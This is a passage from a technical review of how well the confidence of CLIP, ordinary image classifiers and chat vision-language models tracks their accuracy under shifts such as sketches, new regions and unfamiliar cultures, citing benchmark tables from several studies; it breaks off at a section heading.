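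This is good evidence that CLIP's confidence can fall with its accuracy. The figures for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are harder to compare with ImageNet's because CLIP chooses from only 200 labels in those two datasets, which makes the task easier. That is probably why CLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R's artworks than on ordinary photographs.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 fine-tuned ones with 127 ImageNet classifiers. They found that the CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated, contrary to a well-known 2021 result that came mostly from models trained on WIT, OpenAI's own collection of web images and captions. Models trained on LAION, a public collection, behaved differently, and those trained on an 80-million-image subset of it were much worse calibrated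 than the ImageNet classifiers.

### One temperature for many test sets

Temperature scaling removes most of the difference between CLIP models. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), an extended version of the same study, covers 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned models. The researchers fitted a temperature for each model on half of ImageNet's validation set, then measured ECE on the other half and on the altered versions. The table shows averages over the test sets for some of the models.

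| Model | Training data | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | WIT | 59% | 5% | 6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 61% | 13% | 5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 68% | 17% | 6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 72% | 11% | 4% |

Temperature scaling could improve the OpenAI model only a little. The LAION models improved a lot, even though the temperature was fitted on ordinary photographs and most of the test images were of other kinds. This would not have happened if their confidence had stayed high on every kind of image, because a temperature that suited photographs would then have left them far too confident on sketches. One exception is ViTamin-L, a related model with a different design. It had the highest accuracy in one of the study's comparisons (79%), but its ECE fell only from 21% to 17%.

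A temperature fitted on one list of labels can also improve calibration on another. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* fitted a temperature on ImageNet and applied it to three other collections, two of small photographs and one of scenes. For a LAION-trained CLIP, average ECE fell from 6.34% to 2.22%. That is most of the reduction achieved by fitting a temperature on each collection's own labels, which brought average ECE down to 0.91%.

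In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) calibrated 35 models on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch fell substantially. Calibrating with broad labels such as "bag" also worked for narrow ones such as "backpack", though slightly less well. When the calibration images were sampled at random, ECE stopped improving after about 40 to 50 images. A small labelled sample might therefore be enough to fit a temperature for a new region, although the experiment did not test this.

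After temperature scaling on ImageNet, the 35 vision-language models had an average ECE of 0.05, while the average for ordinary ImageNet classifiers rose to 0.15, possibly because some of these classifiers are underconfident on ordinary photographs. The fitted temperature would then raise their confidence on all images, including sketches, where it was already too high.

The poor results for ordinary classifiers agree with older work. According to Guillory and colleagues, a large 2019 evaluation by Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration methods seldom worked well under distribution shift. That evaluation predates CLIP, so it doesn't conflict with the later results.

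Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) report a more extreme case in *Expectation Consistency Loss*. They trained a large vision transformer on ImageNet and measured an ECE of 55.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, which temperature scaling on ImageNet only reduced to 53.7%. They report 1.47% on ordinary ImageNet images, but that figure is hard to interpret because it is identical, including the margin of variation, to their result for a classifier calibrated with labelled sketches. The way they trained the model may be partly responsible for the ECE of 55.8%, since the average for ImageNet classifiers is only 0.15 (15%). Their own method, which adds unlabelled sketches to the training, cut the ECE to 12.9% and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

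### Fine-tuning and prompt tuning

Many users adapt CLIP to their own task before they use it, and this can undo its good calibration. In the extended study by Tu and colleagues, fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy but also raised calibration error on every test set. (The text of the earlier version describes the error as lower, although it also calls the result a trade-off.) The size of the damage depended on the method:

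- LP-FT, which trains a new final layer before the rest of the network, and WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, raised the error slightly. Temperature scaling repaired it.
- FLYP, which continues CLIP's original matching of images with captions, stayed overconfident even after scaling.
- CoOp, Tip-Adapter and PromptSRC, which leave most of the network unchanged, kept the calibration good.

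Liang and colleagues studied a lighter form of adaptation, test-time prompt tuning. It makes altered copies of each test image, keeps those that CLIP classifies most confidently, and adjusts the text prompt to make the average prediction on them more confident. On four altered versions of ImageNet, this raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 60.7%, but ECE rose from 5.0% to 11.9%. When the researchers kept the new answers but restored the original model's confidence, much of the increase in ECE disappeared, so inflated confidence was its main cause.

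Between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, the tuned model's accuracy fell by 21.1 points, and its ECE rose from 10.6% to 15.7%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence fell from about 79.5% to 63.5%. Its confidence was then too high on both sets, but it fell by 16 points, about three-quarters as much as accuracy.

### From sketches to unfamiliar cultures

A classifier can stay calibrated when the images change. Dong and colleagues prove that it does if, at each level of confidence, it is as likely to be right about the new images as about the old ones. To meet this condition, a classifier that is right about 80% of the photographs it labels with 80% confidence must also be right about 80% of the sketches it labels with that confidence, even if far fewer sketches reach it.

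The proof rests on an assumption, which they write as

$$P_{\text{old}}(\text{label} \mid \text{image}) = P_{\text{new}}(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$$

The altered versions of ImageNet roughly satisfy the condition that the same picture has the same correct label in both sets, because the right label for a drawing of a dog is still "dog". Cultural differences can break this condition. Dollar Street labels some cooling pots "refrigerator", while a collection from elsewhere might label the same picture "pot". A model that sees only the picture must give its answer the same confidence in both collections, even though the answer is right in one and wrong in the other, so no single temperature can correct its confidence in both.

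The altered versions are a better guide to familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance, such as a clay hearth used as a stove. But sketches may not be very unfamiliar to CLIP. The web is full of drawings with ordinary captions, and Tu and colleagues cite other researchers who attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training data. Captions that call a clay hearth a stove are probably much rarer. For images that are scarce in the training data, ImageNet classifiers tested on sketches may be a better comparison, and the confidence of those classifiers fell too little.

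A clear photograph of a hearth could also strongly match the label for something else, such as "fireplace", whereas a rough sketch might match several labels weakly, which would lower CLIP's confidence. The hearth photograph is more like the images in ImageNet-A, which are real photographs that mislead classifiers. In Liang and colleagues' results, CLIP had its highest ECE on ImageNet-A.

The correct name may also be missing from the list of options, as in the example of Huobajie. The calibration tests on ImageNet's altered versions don't cover this case, because they always include the right label. When the right label is missing, accuracy is zero, so any confidence the model has in its answer is too high. Temperature scaling can reduce this overconfidence but not eliminate it, because with four labels the largest probability can't go below 25%, however high the temperature.

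With a long list of labels, confidence could in principle fall much further. The extended study by Tu and colleagues also checked whether CLIP's best match was weaker for images from outside ImageNet's classes, including plants, animals, scenes and textures. For the OpenAI ViT-B/16 model, an image from a listed class scored higher than an outside image about 85% of the time. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the listed images also accepted 57% of the outside ones. An unlisted festival that closely resembles a listed one would probably be harder to reject than a texture or a landscape.

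## Satellite and wildlife images sorted by region

Researchers have measured confidence on the altered versions of ImageNet, but those datasets have no place labels. *WILDS* (2020), a set of ten benchmarks for distribution shift, includes collections of satellite and wildlife images that record where each picture was taken. Other researchers have measured calibration on several of them, which provides the closest evidence on how classifiers' confidence responds to a change of place. But the images show land use and animals, so the results reflect geography and scarce training data more than culture. Most of the models tested are also ordinary classifiers rather than VLMs.

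### Land use seen from space

In FMoW-WILDS, a model looks at a satellite image and chooses one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". The images come from more than 200 countries in five regions. Models train on 76,863 images from 2002–2013, and the main test uses 22,108 images of other locations from 2016–2018. Every region appears in both sets, so the test holds out years and locations but not whole regions. *WILDS* gives these accuracies for a standard classifier:

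| Region | New locations, 2002–2013 | New locations, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

Models are usually least accurate on Africa in the later images, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found, but Africa was one of the best regions in the earlier ones. Africa has the second-fewest training images, but Oceania has the fewest and the highest accuracy, so scarce training data can't fully explain the drop. *WILDS* suggests that Oceania's buildings look more like those of regions with plenty of data, while Africa may have changed more between 2002 and 2018. The mix of labels also differs, with fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes in the African images.

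Difficulty alone does not explain the low accuracy on the later African images. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6% when half of the training images came from 2013–2018, with the total number unchanged.

"Africa" is also a very broad label. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same images by country instead, because the images vary so much within each continent. The calibration results below are available only by continent.

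### Confidence in the worst region

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested whether Bayesian deep learning methods reduce overconfidence on FMoW-WILDS and other collections. These methods average the predictions of many plausible versions of a network. The versions should agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which would lower the average confidence where mistakes are likely.

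Seligmann and colleagues report a signed version of expected calibration error (ECE), which leaves out the absolute values:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}$$

A negative sECE means overconfidence. The sECE is the confidence gap with its sign reversed, so an sECE of −0.526 is a confidence gap of +52.6 points. Subtracting the sECE from accuracy gives mean confidence, which the table shows for some of the methods on the 2016–2018 images.

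| Method | Accuracy, worst region | Confidence, worst region | Gap, worst region | Accuracy, all regions | Confidence, all regions | Gap, all regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 31.0% | 83.6% | +52.6 | 51.8% | 87.1% | +35.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30.7% | 82.7% | +52.0 | 51.5% | 86.4% | +34.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 34.2% | 61.3% | +27.1 | 56.9% | 69.7% | +12.8 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 35.3% | 60.6% | +25.3 | 57.1% | 69.3% | +12.2 |
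| Ensemble with Laplace | 30.1% | 42.4% | +12.3 | 51.7% | 49.7% | −2.0 |

The worst region is almost certainly Africa, given how closely the accuracy matches the figure in *WILDS*. There, the single network was 20.8 points less accurate than it was overall but only 3.5 points less confident. CLIP's confidence fell by at least 13.8 points for a similar loss of accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. So this classifier's confidence barely responded to a regional drop in accuracy. (A figure caption in the paper describes the models as underconfident across all regions, but the negative values in its table mean that nearly all were overconfident.)

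Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions from one network while randomly switching off parts of it, made almost no difference. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, roughly halved the gap in the worst region. But much of this improvement came from the ensemble being less confident everywhere. Its gap was still 14.3 points larger in the worst region than overall, compared with 17.3 points for the single network.

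The last row of the table shows how a pooled figure can mislead. An ensemble of networks using the Laplace method, which estimates how uncertain a network's final weights are, was underconfident by only 2 points overall but overconfident by 12.3 points in the worst region. Every method in the comparison was overconfident in that region.

### New cameras and new countries

Confidence tracked accuracy better on iWildCam, another *WILDS* collection. Its photographs come from motion-triggered cameras in many parts of the world. The classifier chooses among 182 classes of animal, and the test uses cameras that supplied no training images. In Seligmann and colleagues' results, a single network's accuracy fell from 81.3% at familiar cameras to 70.8% at new ones, while its mean confidence fell about two-thirds as much, from 91.7% to 84.8%. A deep ensemble was overconfident by only 1.5 points at the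 new cameras.

The shift to new cameras in iWildCam-WILDS is probably milder than the one in Africa, because the dataset splits its cameras at random and a new camera may stand in much the same landscape as a familiar one. Results for the worst camera would be of little use because some locations have only a handful of images and a single mistake can dominate the score, as *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) points out.

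PovertyMap, a third collection, tests how well a model estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images in countries absent from its training. *WILDS* notes that the visual clues can change at a border, since a metal roof may indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another. Because the model predicts a number, calibration here means that a 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. Averaged over many such levels, a single network's intervals fell short of their target coverage by 34.8 percentage points in familiar countries and 38.2 points in new ones. Seligmann and colleagues gave every village an interval of the same width, so the network's intervals couldn't widen in a new country. An ensemble's intervals widen when its members disagree, but its shortfall still grew from 22.8 points in familiar countries to 28.3 in new ones.

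### Calibrating over several regions at once

None of these methods used the region labels, but Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) did in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, mainly to improve accuracy. They imagine a classifier that gives some patients a 90% chance of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a clue whose meaning changes between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. Requiring the classifier to be calibrated in every hospital should make it rely less on that clue.

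This is close to multicalibration, with hospitals or regions as the groups. Wald and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear setting with normally distributed data, a model calibrated across enough sufficiently varied domains must ignore all such unreliable features. The classification version of the proof requires more than twice as many domains as unreliable features. The proof doesn't cover a deep network with five regions, and Wald and colleagues present it as motivation for the method rather than a guarantee.

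They compared three ways of calibrating the FMoW classifier. Pooled calibration fits one rising curve that converts scores into probabilities, using validation images from all regions together. Robust calibration chooses the curve $z$ that minimises the squared error in whichever region has the largest error:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \max_e \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i}) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

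Here $f_{e,i}$ is the score for image $i$ from region $e$, $y_i$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not, and $N_e$ is the number of images from that region. The third method, CLOvE, retrains the network's top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each region.

| Method | Accuracy in the worst region |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 32.6% |
| Pooled calibration | 33.1% |
| Robust calibration | 37.2% |
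| CLOvE | 44.2% |

Calibration helped when it took the regions into account, but pooled calibration made little difference. Wald and colleagues found the same ranking when they started from classifiers trained with two other algorithms. However, FMoW has one validation set from 2002–2013 and another from 2013–2016, and if they used the later one, part of the improvement could come from the newer images.

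They also report only accuracy for FMoW, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence became more accurate in Africa. Even robust calibration applies one curve to every region, as a single temperature does, so it can calibrate them all only if answers with the same score are right equally often in each region.

### One temperature in three Japanese regions

Temperature scaling also applies one correction everywhere. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) measured its effect region by region in *SATOYAMACT*. They collected 12,642 cropped camera-trap images of animals from Mie, Shizuoka and Wakayama, about three-quarters of them in night-time infrared. They then trained a simple classifier on features from an unchanged BioCLIP, a relative of CLIP that specialises in biology, to recognise five species: sika deer, raccoon dog, wild boar, Japanese macaque and Japanese hare. For each test,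 they trained the classifier on two regions and held out the third.

| Held-out region | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | 83.9% | 0.047 | 0.021 | 98.7% |
| Shizuoka | 81.6% | 0.069 | 0.031 | 98.6% |
| Wakayama | 59.3% | 0.088 | 0.147 | 81.5% |

Before scaling, confidence was lower in Wakayama, the hardest region, than in Mie. The ECEs imply that mean confidence was at least 79.2% in Mie and at most 68.1% in Wakayama, a drop of at least 11 points. Accuracy was 24.6 points lower in Wakayama. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers for Mie and Wakayama were trained on different pairs of regions.

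Temperature scaling more than halved the ECE in Mie and Shizuoka but raised it by two-thirds in Wakayama. Inoshita and colleagues don't report the fitted temperatures or whether the classifiers were over- or underconfident. One likely explanation, as with the ImageNet classifiers tested on sketches, is that the classifier was underconfident on the images used to fit the temperature, so scaling also raised its confidence in Wakayama, where it was already too high.

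Some of the mistakes in Wakayama support this explanation. The classifier labelled hares, wild boars and raccoon dogs as sika deer with probabilities of 97% to 99%. The most common animals also differ by region, with deer and boar in Wakayama, raccoon dogs in Mie, and deer and macaques in Shizuoka. As with the African satellite images, a different mix of labels may explain part of the problem.

The format of the images does not explain Wakayama's low accuracy. The Mie images were still photographs and those from the other two regions were video, but when the researchers used only video, accuracy was 53.1% in Wakayama and 83.6% in Shizuoka. A stronger image model, DINOv2, reached 80.3% in Wakayama, 16 points below its average in the other two regions. The calibration results cover only the BioCLIP classifier, so a single temperature might work better with DINOv2.

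### Keeping only the most confident answers

Confidence was still useful in Wakayama. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 59.3% to 81.5%, so the other half must have been right only about 37% of the time. A wildlife officer could accept the confident half and send the rest to an expert.

Selecting the more confident half of the answers works even when the level of confidence is wrong, because the selection depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Treating the two halves as two levels of confidence gives a rough AUROC of 0.73 in Wakayama, the hardest region, and 0.77 in Mie, the easiest. By this measure, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well in Wakayama as in Mie.

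A fixed threshold is riskier. If an officer accepts every answer above 90% confidence because that rule worked in Mie, more mistakes will get through in Wakayama, where the model is overconfident. Even in the top half, 18.5% of the answers are wrong in Wakayama, compared with only 1.3% in Mie.

Confidence was less useful for identifying animals as outside the five listed species. In Mie, an image of a listed species received higher confidence than an image of an unlisted species 96% of the time. In Wakayama, this happened only 66% of the time, and chance would be 50%.

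Ranking answers by confidence also helps less when accuracy falls sharply. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite and aerial images and tested simple classifiers built on 16 image models. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Almost every model became more overconfident, and neither ensembles nor temperature scaling fitted on clear images fixed this. Abstaining on the least confident answers still left many errors, because the models had given those errors high confidence.

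The study tested simulated damage rather than a regional shift, but it offers a possible reason why confidence can stay high. Models trained on satellite or aerial images were about as well calibrated on clear images as those trained on ordinary photographs, but they became more overconfident as the images got worse. Their internal features and confidence changed less than those of the other models, even though they lost about as much accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because the evidence is correlational. None of the 152 papers they checked on models for satellite and aerial images reported a calibration measure, so there is little evidence on whether these newer models are as overconfident in Africa as the older FMoW classifiers.

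## Questions about local food, dress and festivals

The satellite and wildlife studies measured confidence by region but had little to do with culture. Several benchmarks test chat VLMs on local food, dress and festivals and compare accuracy across dozens of countries, but the four best suited to this question do not report confidence. Three other experiments record models' wrong answers, which gives indirect evidence of how firmly the models commit to a mistake.

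### Accuracy by region

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Nayak, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduces CulturalVQA, a set of 2,378 questions about images from 11 countries. Annotators from each country wrote questions that people from their own culture would find easy and outsiders would find hard. One question is about the name of the pot that a woman is using to make Ethiopian coffee (a jebena). Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 grades the answers. For the three models that the researchers checked, GPT-4's grades matched human grades 73% to 79% of the time.

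GPT-4o averaged 61.4%, and the best open model, InternVL 1.5, averaged 46.2%. InternVL's accuracy varied more by country, from 26.6% on Ethiopia to 71.4% on the United States. Some of this variation comes from the questions. Nayak and colleagues also graded local people's answers against each other and found over 80% agreement for Iran but only 61.8% for Nigeria and 56.1% for Rwanda, possibly because customs differ within those countries. Local disagreement doesn't explain the whole gap between countries, because GPT-4o was more than 13 points below local people on Nigeria, Ethiopia, Iran, India and Turkey, but less than 7 points below them on Canada and the United States.

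CVQA (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,374 questions that local speakers wrote about images from 30 countries, in their own languages and in English. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored 75.4% in English. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, scored 49.6%, and its accuracy fell to 30% when it had to choose among the same four answers without seeing them listed in the prompt. Romero and colleagues warn that comparing countries may be unfair, because some teams wrote simple identification questions and others wrote questions that need deeper knowledge.

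*CultureVLM* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers far more places, with 31,382 test questions on 188 countries and regions. GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles and web images, and people checked them. *BLEnD-Vis* has four-option questions on everyday life in 16 regions. The model is given a picture of, for example, a food, a sport or a celebration and picks the region it belongs to, so the task is close to guessing where a photograph was taken. An image generator made all 4,916 pictures. In a comparison, models scored only 1.7 points lower on generated pictures than on real ones, but a generator that has learned little about Algeria may leave out clues that an Algerian would recognise.

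The table gives one low and one high result from each benchmark. For CVQA these are examples and not necessarily the extremes.

| Benchmark | Model | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA | GPT-4o | Nigeria, 43.3% | Brazil, 76.4% |
| CVQA, in English | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mongolia, 40% | Brazil, 60.7% |
| CultureVLM | LLaMA-3.2-Vision 11B | Africa, 74.6% | Americas, 80.9% |
| BLEnD-Vis, with images | Average of 12 models | Algeria, 53.3% | China, 82.2% |

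The size of the regional gap depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o's scores differed by 33 points between countries on CulturalVQA, but by only 2.2 points between continents on Liu and colleagues' test, from 88.7% for Africa to 90.9% for the Americas. Averaging over a whole continent hides differences between countries. Liu and colleagues' test also lets models pick answers from a list, which is easier than producing a local word, and GPT-4o probably benefited from having written the questions.

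Training can close much of the gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-Vision on a larger set of their automatically generated questions. Its accuracy rose to 92.0% for Africa and 93.1% for the Americas, which reduced the difference from 6.4 points to 1.1.

GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on CVQA, scoring 74.7% to GPT-4o's 75.4% on English questions that did not name the country. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, a study by Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, reports GPT-5's score in its supplement as a large improvement, but the comparison is with an older open model that scored 48.7% and omits GPT-4o. GPT-5 did do better than GPT-4o on WorldCuisines, a set of multiple-choice questions about food. It identified 92.7% of dishes, up from 88.4%, and 78.4% of their countries, up from 66.5%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so current models may score higher.

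None of these benchmarks reports confidence by region or any measure of calibration. Romero and colleagues came closest. For some open models, they took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer. That probability is an internal measure of confidence, but they published only accuracy.

### Accepting false descriptions

A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show whether the model also thought the right option was plausible. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) asked about each option separately. Their benchmark, M2CQA, has 9,990 samples from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each sample pairs an image with one true statement and two false but plausible ones, and the model judges each statement as true or false. In one sample, the true statement calls a weapon a traditional khanjar (a curved dagger), and the false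 ones call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. GPT-4.1 wrote the statements, and the researchers dropped any question that both GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash could answer without seeing the image.

Their main measure is the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR). Writing $Q^+$ for the true statement, it is

$$\text{CFHR} = \frac{\text{Acc}(Q^+) - \text{Acc}(\text{all three statements})}{\text{Acc}(Q^+)}$$

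This rate is the share of images on which the model accepts at least one false statement, counting only images on which it also accepts the true one. Suppose a photograph shows a lantern in a street decorated for Ramadan. A model that accepts "Ramadan" and rejects "Christmas Eve" and "Diwali" passes. A model that accepts both "Ramadan" and "Christmas Eve" fails, which raises its rate. If the model rejects "Ramadan", the image is excluded, whatever the model answers for the other two.

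In Modern Standard Arabic, Gemma-3-27B accepted 93% of the true statements and had a CFHR of 30%. Out of every 100 images, it accepted the true statement on 93, but on about 28 of those it also accepted at least one false statement. It judged all three statements correctly on the remaining 65 or so. Random guessing would give a CFHR of 75%, because it would reject both false statements only a quarter of the time.

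Mousi and colleagues tested three prompts. One asked only for "true" or "false", one asked for the answer and then a justification, and one asked for the reasoning before the answer. The table shows the CFHR for each prompt and the share of true statements the model accepted under the plain prompt.

| Language | Model | True statements accepted | CFHR, plain | CFHR, answer first | CFHR, reasoning first |
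|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| English | Gemma-3-27B | 94% | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| English | Fanar-Oryx | 94% | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| English | AIN | 93% | 14% | 11% | 25% |
| Standard Arabic | Qwen3-VL-32B | 88% | 14% | 11% | 15% |
| Standard Arabic | Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 30% | 27% | 23% |
| Standard Arabic | Fanar-Oryx | 74% | 14% | 11% | 34% |
| Standard Arabic | AIN | 95% | 55% | 35% | 66% |
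| Arabic dialects | Qwen3-VL-32B | 88% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Arabic dialects | Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 32% | 31% | 24% |
| Arabic dialects | Fanar-Oryx | 71% | 15% | 11% | 39% |
| Arabic dialects | AIN | 97% | 79% | 43% | 63% |

Under the plain prompt, every model had a higher CFHR in Arabic than in English, and higher still in the Egyptian and Levantine dialects. Because the images were the same in every language, the increase must come from how the models handle Arabic or from the translations, not from unfamiliar images. Machine translation systems produced the translations, and Arabic speakers rated a sample of them highly.

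Fanar-Oryx and AIN are both versions of Qwen with extra training on Arabic language and culture, but they made opposite errors. In the dialects, AIN accepted nearly every true statement but also 62% of the false ones, so it was mostly answering "true" whether or not the statement was correct. Fanar-Oryx had a low CFHR but rejected 29% of the true statements. A model's CFHR can therefore reflect how readily it answers "true" to any statement. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* found a similar lean towards "yes" in Qwen3-VL-8B.

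Asking models for a justification after their answer lowered the CFHR in almost every case. Because the justification comes after the answer, the instruction itself must have changed the answer. In most cases it also made models accept fewer true statements, so part of the improvement may come from models answering "false" more often overall.

The effect of reasoning first was less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. Compared with answering first, it raised the CFHR for Qwen, Fanar-Oryx and AIN but lowered it for Gemma in all three language settings. The scoring may exaggerate the increases because Mousi and colleagues counted any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so a garbled reply to a false statement would count as a hallucination. When AIN reasoned first, its accuracy on Standard Arabic fell for both true and false statements, which would happen if some replies were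 unreadable.

The paper's main example of harmful reasoning doesn't explain why models accept more false statements when they reason first, because it shows a model rejecting a true one. The statement described star anise as common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a dish of biryani. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted the statement when it answered before reasoning. When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise but rejected the statement because the spice is more typical of South and East Asia. The CFHR doesn't count rejected true statements.

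### What an accepted statement reveals about confidence

A model that accepts a false statement commits to an answer, but the answer does not show what probability the model gave it. A model that gives "true" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both answer "true". Mousi and colleagues acknowledge that true-or-false judgments do not capture such differences.

If a model answers "true" whenever it considers a statement more than 50% likely, then accepting two contradictory statements shows that it gives at least one of them too much probability. For example, if it accepts both "Ramadan" and "Christmas Eve" for the same lantern, the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, although at most one of the statements can be right. The CFHR can't distinguish a tiny excess, such as 51% for each statement, from a very large one, such as 99% for each.

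The argument also holds only if no two of the statements can both be true. Two annotators checked 15% of the samples and agreed 77.5% of the time on whether a statement was correct, so some of the false statements are debatable.

M2CQA also can't show whether models accept more false statements about unfamiliar cultures than about familiar ones. All its images come from one part of the world, and Mousi and colleagues combine the results for all 17 countries.

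### Fires named as famous festivals

Multiple-choice and true-or-false tests present the model with wrong answers. In Yu and colleagues' study of fire photographs, models had to supply the name themselves. Of the 77 images, 30 were from Western festivals, 37 were from other traditions and 10 showed emergencies. The table shows the range of accuracy across the nine models and GPT-4o's result averaged over two versions.

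| Event | Place | Range across models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man | United States | 60–100% | 100% |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 0–100% | 100% |
| Guy Fawkes Night | Britain | 0–100% | 33% |
| Lewes Bonfire | England | 0–70% | 70% |
| Samhuinn | Scotland | 0–10% | 7% |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 0–43% | 43% |
| Sadeh | Iran | 0–14% | 5% |
| Huobajie | China | 0% | 0% |
| Emergencies | – | 70–100% | 100% |

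The pattern fits a bias toward famous festivals better than the Western bias that Yu and colleagues describe. Seven of the nine models did better on Peru's Inti Raymi than on Scotland's Samhuinn, and the other two got neither right. Some of the percentages are also based on very few photographs. Every score for Guy Fawkes Night is a multiple of a third, which suggests that it had only about three images.

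The models mistook emergencies for celebrations fairly rarely, averaging 89% accuracy on the ten emergency images. Yu and colleagues list five models that named a festival. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered Las Fallas, while both Aya Vision models and the smaller Qwen model answered Guy Fawkes Night. The paper's tables disagree on whether the larger Qwen model answered Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man. The researchers deliberately used a leading prompt as a stress test, so the error rate would probably be lower with a neutral question.

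Other wrong answers were vague. For a photograph of Huobajie, Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered "bonfire festival", which is true but counts as a mistake because the prompt asked for a specific name. A vague answer may be a sign of doubt, or the model may never have learned the name and be confident in the description. In either case, "bonfire festival" misleads a user less than "Guy Fawkes Night" does, but accuracy scores count both as equally wrong.

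### Adding a flag or a landmark

Irawan and colleagues tested how easily a misleading clue changes a model's answer. They took pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from more than 50 countries and added the flag of another country, one of its landmarks, or both. In one version, they pasted the clue into a corner of the picture, at most a fifth of its width and height. In the other, an image generator redrew the object in a new scene containing the clue. The models had to name the object and the country it originally came from.

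Across 14 model settings, which include several models tested with different amounts of reasoning, average accuracy fell by 8.4 points with pasted pictures and 17.3 points with generated scenes. Flags lowered accuracy more than landmarks did. The largest drop was 18.4 points with pasted flags and 6.9 points with pasted landmarks. The results for pasted pictures are easier to interpret because the original object stays unchanged. A garment redrawn in a generated scene may be harder to recognise even without a flag, and Irawan and colleagues do not report a test on redrawn images without added clues.

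The table shows how a pasted flag affects country accuracy. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that named the flag's country when the flag was from a nearby country.

| Model | No flag | Flag of a distant country | Flag of a nearby country | Errors that followed the nearby flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 75.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 81.6% |
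| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 53.8% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 94.3% |

GPT-5 and Gemini mostly ignored a flag that made little geographical sense but often followed one from a nearby country. They seem to have identified roughly where an object came from but been unsure of the country, and so relied on the flag. Qwen3-VL-8B followed almost any flag. GPT-5 also lost proportionally more accuracy on objects from several poorly represented regions, including Africa, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa, though not from Southeast Asia.

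Irawan and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest that reasoning gave significant protection, although their paper concludes that it did not. With the flag of a nearby country, the model's accuracy was 35.1% at the minimal reasoning setting, 44.5% at low and 49.8% at high. Without a flag, accuracy at the minimal and high settings differed by only 3.3 points.

Gemini's reasoning also expressed doubt that its answers left out. In sample cases where it was wrong, the reasoning often included phrases like "Am I correct? I am not sure", but the researchers had asked for only a name and a country in a fixed format. A user would have seen the same kind of answer whether Gemini had hesitated or had concluded "Definitely Romania", as it did in another example with both a flag and a landmark.

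### Replacing the unfamiliar with the familiar

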